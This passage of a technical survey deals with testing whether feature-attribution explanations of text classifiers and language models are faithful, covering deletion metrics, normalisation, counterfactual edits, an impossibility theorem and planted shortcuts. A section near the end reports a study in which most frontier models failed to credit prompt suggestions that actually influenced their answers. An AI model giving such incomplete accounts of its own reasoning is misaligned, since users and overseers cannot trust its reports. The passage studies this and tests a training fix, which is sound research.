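Suppose a model refuses a loan, and a method ranks two words of the letter above all others. These are hypothetical probabilities of refusal:

| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| Full letter | 0.90 |
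| Without the top two words | 0.40 |
| Only the top two words | 0.85 |
| Without two random words | 0.55 |

Comprehensiveness is $0.90 - 0.40 = 0.50$, and sufficiency is $0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05$. Removing two random words lowers the probability by 0.35, so comprehensiveness is only 0.15 above the random baseline, though both scores look excellent on their own. One random pair may be unrepresentative, so it makes sense to try about twenty and count how many lower the probability by at least 0.50.

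Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. If a letter gives the applicant's salary twice and either sentence is enough for approval, each sentence alone has perfect sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness. If the model needs both the salary and the rent, the sentence giving either one has high comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency. An analyst who reports only one measure can make either explanation look good or bad by choosing which one.

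For generated text, Nguyen recommends a test that changes only the features that could receive importance, keeps everything else fixed, and measures the same quantity that the importance scores explain. If the scores explain a fixed answer, the test should measure the probability of that answer again instead of letting the model write a new one.

### Testing removal with more removal

Leave-one-out ranks words by how much the score falls when each is removed, so no other ranking can do better on a test that deletes only the top-ranked word. Tests with more deletions have a similar problem. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) optimised comprehensiveness and sufficiency directly with beam search, which builds a removal order step by step and keeps only the best few partial orders. Even when it kept only one partial order, the search beat LIME on these measures and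 was more than ten times faster. Anyone who defines a good explanation by these two measures therefore has little reason to use another method.

A deletion test can still reveal when the effects of single removals don't predict the effect of removing several parts together, as with the repeated salary. But a good result shows only that the ranking predicts the effects of further removals of the same kind. If every mask makes a model more likely to refuse, this affects both the scores and the test. The analyst can reduce this risk by using a different replacement in the test, for example by scoring sentences by deleting them and then testing the top-ranked ones by rewriting them.

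### Comparing different models

Deletion tests are especially misleading when used to compare models. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that rates "The beautiful images and solemn words" as 99.1% likely to be positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowers this to 71.7%. Masking "The" and "and" as well raises it to 94.8%, although "words" is the only word left.

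One test masked words in order of importance until the predicted label changed, and gave a model a higher score the sooner its label changed. On Wikipedia comments, BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8, although the two were about equally good at detecting toxic comments. RoBERTa's label never changed for 86% of the texts, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments were inoffensive, and masking words in an inoffensive comment shouldn't make it toxic. RoBERTa's low score may therefore reflect a strength of the model rather than poor explanations.

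Even perfectly correct importance scores can get different marks. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with the area over the perturbation curve, which averages the fall in the score over all $N$ steps of a deletion test:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without the first } i \text{ features})\big]$$

They compare two linear models with four features, all equal to 1. The true importance of each feature is its coefficient:

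| Coefficients | AOPC, most important first | AOPC, least important first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The second model looks better explained only because it relies on fewer features. Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal can reach for the same model and text:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

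Both linear models now score 1 when the most important features are removed first. In real classifiers, the limits varied widely. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the limit for the first model but far below it for the second.

Normalising the comprehensiveness results on five datasets changed the order of the models much more than the order of the explanation methods. The rank correlation between the original and normalised results was 0.25 to 0.93 for models and 0.81 to 0.99 for methods. An analyst who compares methods on one model can therefore usually skip the normalisation. Skipping it also saves computation, because finding the limits by beam search takes about $BN^2$ model runs, where $B$ is the number of partial orders the search keeps. With $N = 30$ sentences and $B = 5$, that is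 4,500 runs, or two and a half hours at two seconds each. One of the five datasets needed $B = 1{,}000$.

Normalisation also can't correct a model's odd reactions to masks. Even after normalisation, the best explanation method scored 0.75 for one BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the methods' assumptions fit RoBERTa less well, but they did not test this.

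### Gentler and more natural tests

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) replaces whole-word removal with soft masking. To measure comprehensiveness, the method sets each number in a word's embedding to zero with a probability equal to the word's importance score. To measure sufficiency, it keeps each number with that probability. The test therefore uses the scores themselves, not only their ranking, and no word has to disappear completely.

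Zhao and Aletras checked each test by counting how often a real method's scores did better on it than random scores for the same text. Soft masking raised this share from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Chance is 0.5, so three of the four figures are below chance and the best is barely above it. Ties may explain part of this, since the measures treat any rise in the predicted probability as no change, and ties don't count towards the share. But the results don't show that soft masking measures faithfulness reliably. Soft masking also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score removes twice as much of the text without changing the ranking. It needs access to the embeddings, and Zhao and Aletras tested it only on BERT-type classifiers.

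A test can also replace the top-ranked words with natural text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) introduces such a test for autoregressive models, which write from left to right and are usually not trained on masked text. The test hides the top 10% of the tokens, and a second model, the editor, fills the gaps with text meant to change the predicted label. If the label stays the same, the test hides another 10%, up to 50%. The more faithful the ranking, the fewer replacements the editor should need to change the label.

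The editors' texts were much more natural than ordinary removals. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model with leave-one-out rankings, 33% of the texts with erased tokens and 93% of those with masks were out of distribution, compared with 1% to 11% of the edited ones. For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the task, hardly any texts were out of distribution, whatever the replacement. With one of the editors, the average share of tokens hidden for the fine-tuned model was:

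| Ranking | SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | AG News (news topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 29.1% | 42.9% |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 36.1% | 43.1% |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% | 43.3% | 43.8% |
| Random | 44.6% | 43.8% | 44.0% |

Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings. Integrated Gradients may have done poorly partly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps between the empty and the real input. On AG News, no method did much better than random.

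The test is itself biased, because filling some gaps can change a text's meaning more than filling others. An editor can make a favourable review unfavourable by filling the gap left by an adjective, but it can change little by filling the gap left by "the". A ranking that always put adjectives first might therefore do well on the test regardless of which words the model relied on.

Counterfactual tests can also examine explanations that a model writes. Atanasova and colleagues introduced one such test in 2023, which Sun describes as widely used. The analyst inserts a word into the input, and if the prediction changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word. Newer versions measure changes in the answer probabilities, so the label does not have to change. Sun adapted the test to explanations of a model's uncertainty. In related work on supplied documents, Sun found that highlights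 with high faithfulness scores did not necessarily show well whether the model had used the documents, so a general faithfulness score cannot replace a test of the specific claim.

Retraining avoids testing the model on unfamiliar inputs. The researcher removes the top-ranked words from every training text, trains the model again and measures how much accuracy falls. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that this takes a lot of computation and is often impractical. Comparing five methods at four removal rates with three random seeds takes 60 training runs, and users of a closed model can't retrain it from scratch. If the researcher repeats only the fine-tuning, a large model keeps what it learned about the removed words during pretraining. As with refitting on tabular data, the result also describes the retrained model rather than the original.

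### Useful rankings from scores that don't add up

In Nguyen's experiments with OLMoE, the Integrated Gradients scores did not add up to the total change in the output, but their rankings beat random orders for 91% of the output tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test. The size of the error in the sum correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22). Nguyen concludes that the scores' failure to add up is a poor reason to reject a ranking.

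This is convincing, but beating a random order is a weak test, since a second random order would do so about half the time. The rankings also covered formatting tokens, so part of the advantage may come from removing the start-of-text marker early, which can disrupt a model without revealing anything about the question.

### The impossibility theorem

Scores that do add up can still be uninformative. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every method with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

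- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose two models score a reference letter that mentions five years of experience. Everything else in the letter is fixed, and the baseline consists of the same letter with one year and with ten years:

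| Years | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Both models average 0.3 on the baseline and give 0.6 for five years, so completeness requires an importance score of 0.3 in both. The importance score doesn't show whether a sixth year would raise the output, as it does in model A, or lower it, as it does in model B.

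The proof generalises this construction. For any two ways a model could behave near an input, Bilodeau and colleagues construct two models that behave in those ways but give the feature the same importance score, by adjusting the models' outputs further away. Now take any rule that uses the scores to decide which behaviour a model has. Its sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the probability of correctly reporting its absence. In the worst case,

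$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

which a coin toss also achieves.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary within some range around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside that range. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and their SHAP values do show what happens when a feature changes.

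The published proof is for continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues state that it extends to discrete features with more than a few values, which would include a slot that many words can fill. The proof does not cover a word that is only present or absent, because that feature has just two values, but the same problem occurs there. In the loan examples, each sentence had a Shapley value of 1/2 whether deleting it changed nothing or reversed the decision.

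To test how often the scores mislead outside the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. They tested no text datasets, so the size of the problem for language models is unknown.

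The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Leave-one-out is not complete, and its scores give exactly the change in the model's output when each feature is removed. Nguyen notes that the theorem doesn't apply to Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, because the scores there don't sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and the baseline. Failing this condition doesn't make the scores more informative.

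Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to test the specific question by running the model on changed inputs. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether changing one feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature. With $n$ random changes, a simple test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

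$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five model runs give $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$. Testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000 runs, so the direct approach works best for narrow questions. Answering "Would the model still approve this loan if the job were temporary?" takes only one edited version of the letter and enough sampled answers. Importance scores are still useful for deciding which changes to test.

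*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a related, computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rank the features differently (the Rashomon property). Someone explaining one fixed model can accept that a retrained model would have another ranking, but someone drawing conclusions about the data can't.

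### Planting a known influence

None of these tests has a correct answer to compare the scores with. A planted-feature test creates one by training the model to rely on a known feature. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposes a protocol for checking whether explanation methods find lexical shortcuts, which are words a text classifier has learned to use as easy clues to the label. For example, an analyst could add the invented word "zorvex" to the refused letters in the training data, train the classifier, and confirm that adding "zorvex" to new letters turns approvals into refusals. A faithful method should then rank "zorvex" at or near the top. A random ranking of the words in a 100-word letter would put it first 1% of the time.

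In the study, versions of popular methods that others had dismissed as inferior could find shortcuts better than the recommended versions. This is a good reason to test methods this way on one's own model and settings rather than choose one from a published ranking.

A method that finds a single decisive word may still miss a fact stated twice or two words that matter only together, so it makes sense to plant these as well. With a large language model, the analyst can plant the influence in the prompt instead of the training data. For example, an instruction might tell the model to refuse anyone who mentions a bicycle, and a sentence in the letter might mention one. If removing either the instruction or the sentence restores the approval, both should receive high scores. Vitale and colleagues used an irrelevant sentence about zebras for the opposite test, where the correct score was zero.

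Checking whether explanations are stable is simpler but proves less. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, 2021) swapped fewer than 10% of the words in a text without changing the predicted label. For LIME and Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the explanations before and after the swaps fell by over 20% on average. This may be because the explanations are fragile, but a model can also reach the same label for different reasons after the swaps, in which case a faithful explanation should change.

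### Asking the model what it relied on

Researchers can also use known influences to grade a model's own account of its answer. On the financial tables, a model's stated directions could be compared only with SHAP values. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) put a suggested answer into the prompt, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They told the model to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information that its answer depended on, or "none".

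To measure the suggestion's real influence, they sampled four more answers without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in the four answers without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model didn't follow it, or if the model gave the same answer at least three times without it. They left out the cases in between.

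Nine of the eleven frontier models credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that influenced them. The rate was 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17% for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the non-influential ones, so its statements gave little information about which suggestions had influenced it. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%. The results also depended on where the information appeared. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited 8% of influential user suggestions but 92% of influential answer keys in its system prompt.

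Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models with a method called CREDIT. It takes a model's own responses, replaces the final line with the correct statement according to the four extra answers, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The table shows the error rates for user suggestions before and after training:

| Model | Influential suggestions omitted | Non-influential suggestions credited |
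|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

Training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning instead did not help the user. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential cases) was 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50, chance level, in the final statement.

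These error rates overstate what the models learned. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it has a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion without being influenced by it. A harder test uses only answers that match the suggestion, so this rule performs at chance. CREDIT reached 0.69 to 0.82 on this test, so the models learned something beyond matching. On a larger set that included questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B omitted 32% of the influential suggestions.

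The training also transferred only partly. Qwen3-8B improved on two kinds of information it had not seen in training, but hardly at all on notes in the system prompt. A version trained only on user suggestions became worse at crediting web search results. When the prompt contained two conflicting sources, the trained Qwen models credited another AI's answer in only 8% to 9% of the cases where it was influential.

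The labels have limits too. If a model gives the suggested answer half of the time without the suggestion, a label based on four samples will be "influential" 31% of the time, "non-influential" 31% of the time and "unclear" otherwise. Like leave-one-out, the definition also misses repeated information. If two sources suggest the same answer and either alone is enough to produce it, neither counts as influential.

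Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained models observe their own reasoning, and they recommend rerunning the model without each piece of information when the stakes are high. Getting a statement from the model takes little compute and helps choose what to remove first, but the evidence comes from the removal.

### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies in general. For perturbation scores on text, a shorter list covers the choices that most often change the result:

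1. The question, the model version and the explained score, including what stayed fixed and which features could receive importance.
2. The units of text and how the analyst or program divided them.
3. The replacement for absent text and, for infilling, how often it restored the original word.
4. The scoring method, the share of text removed at a time and the number of model calls.
5. The number of sampled answers and how much the scores changed in a repeat run.
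6. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency next to the results for random removal, preferably with a second kind of replacement.
7. The result of a planted-feature test with the same settings, if there was one.
8. The model's output after the specific change that the conclusion is about.
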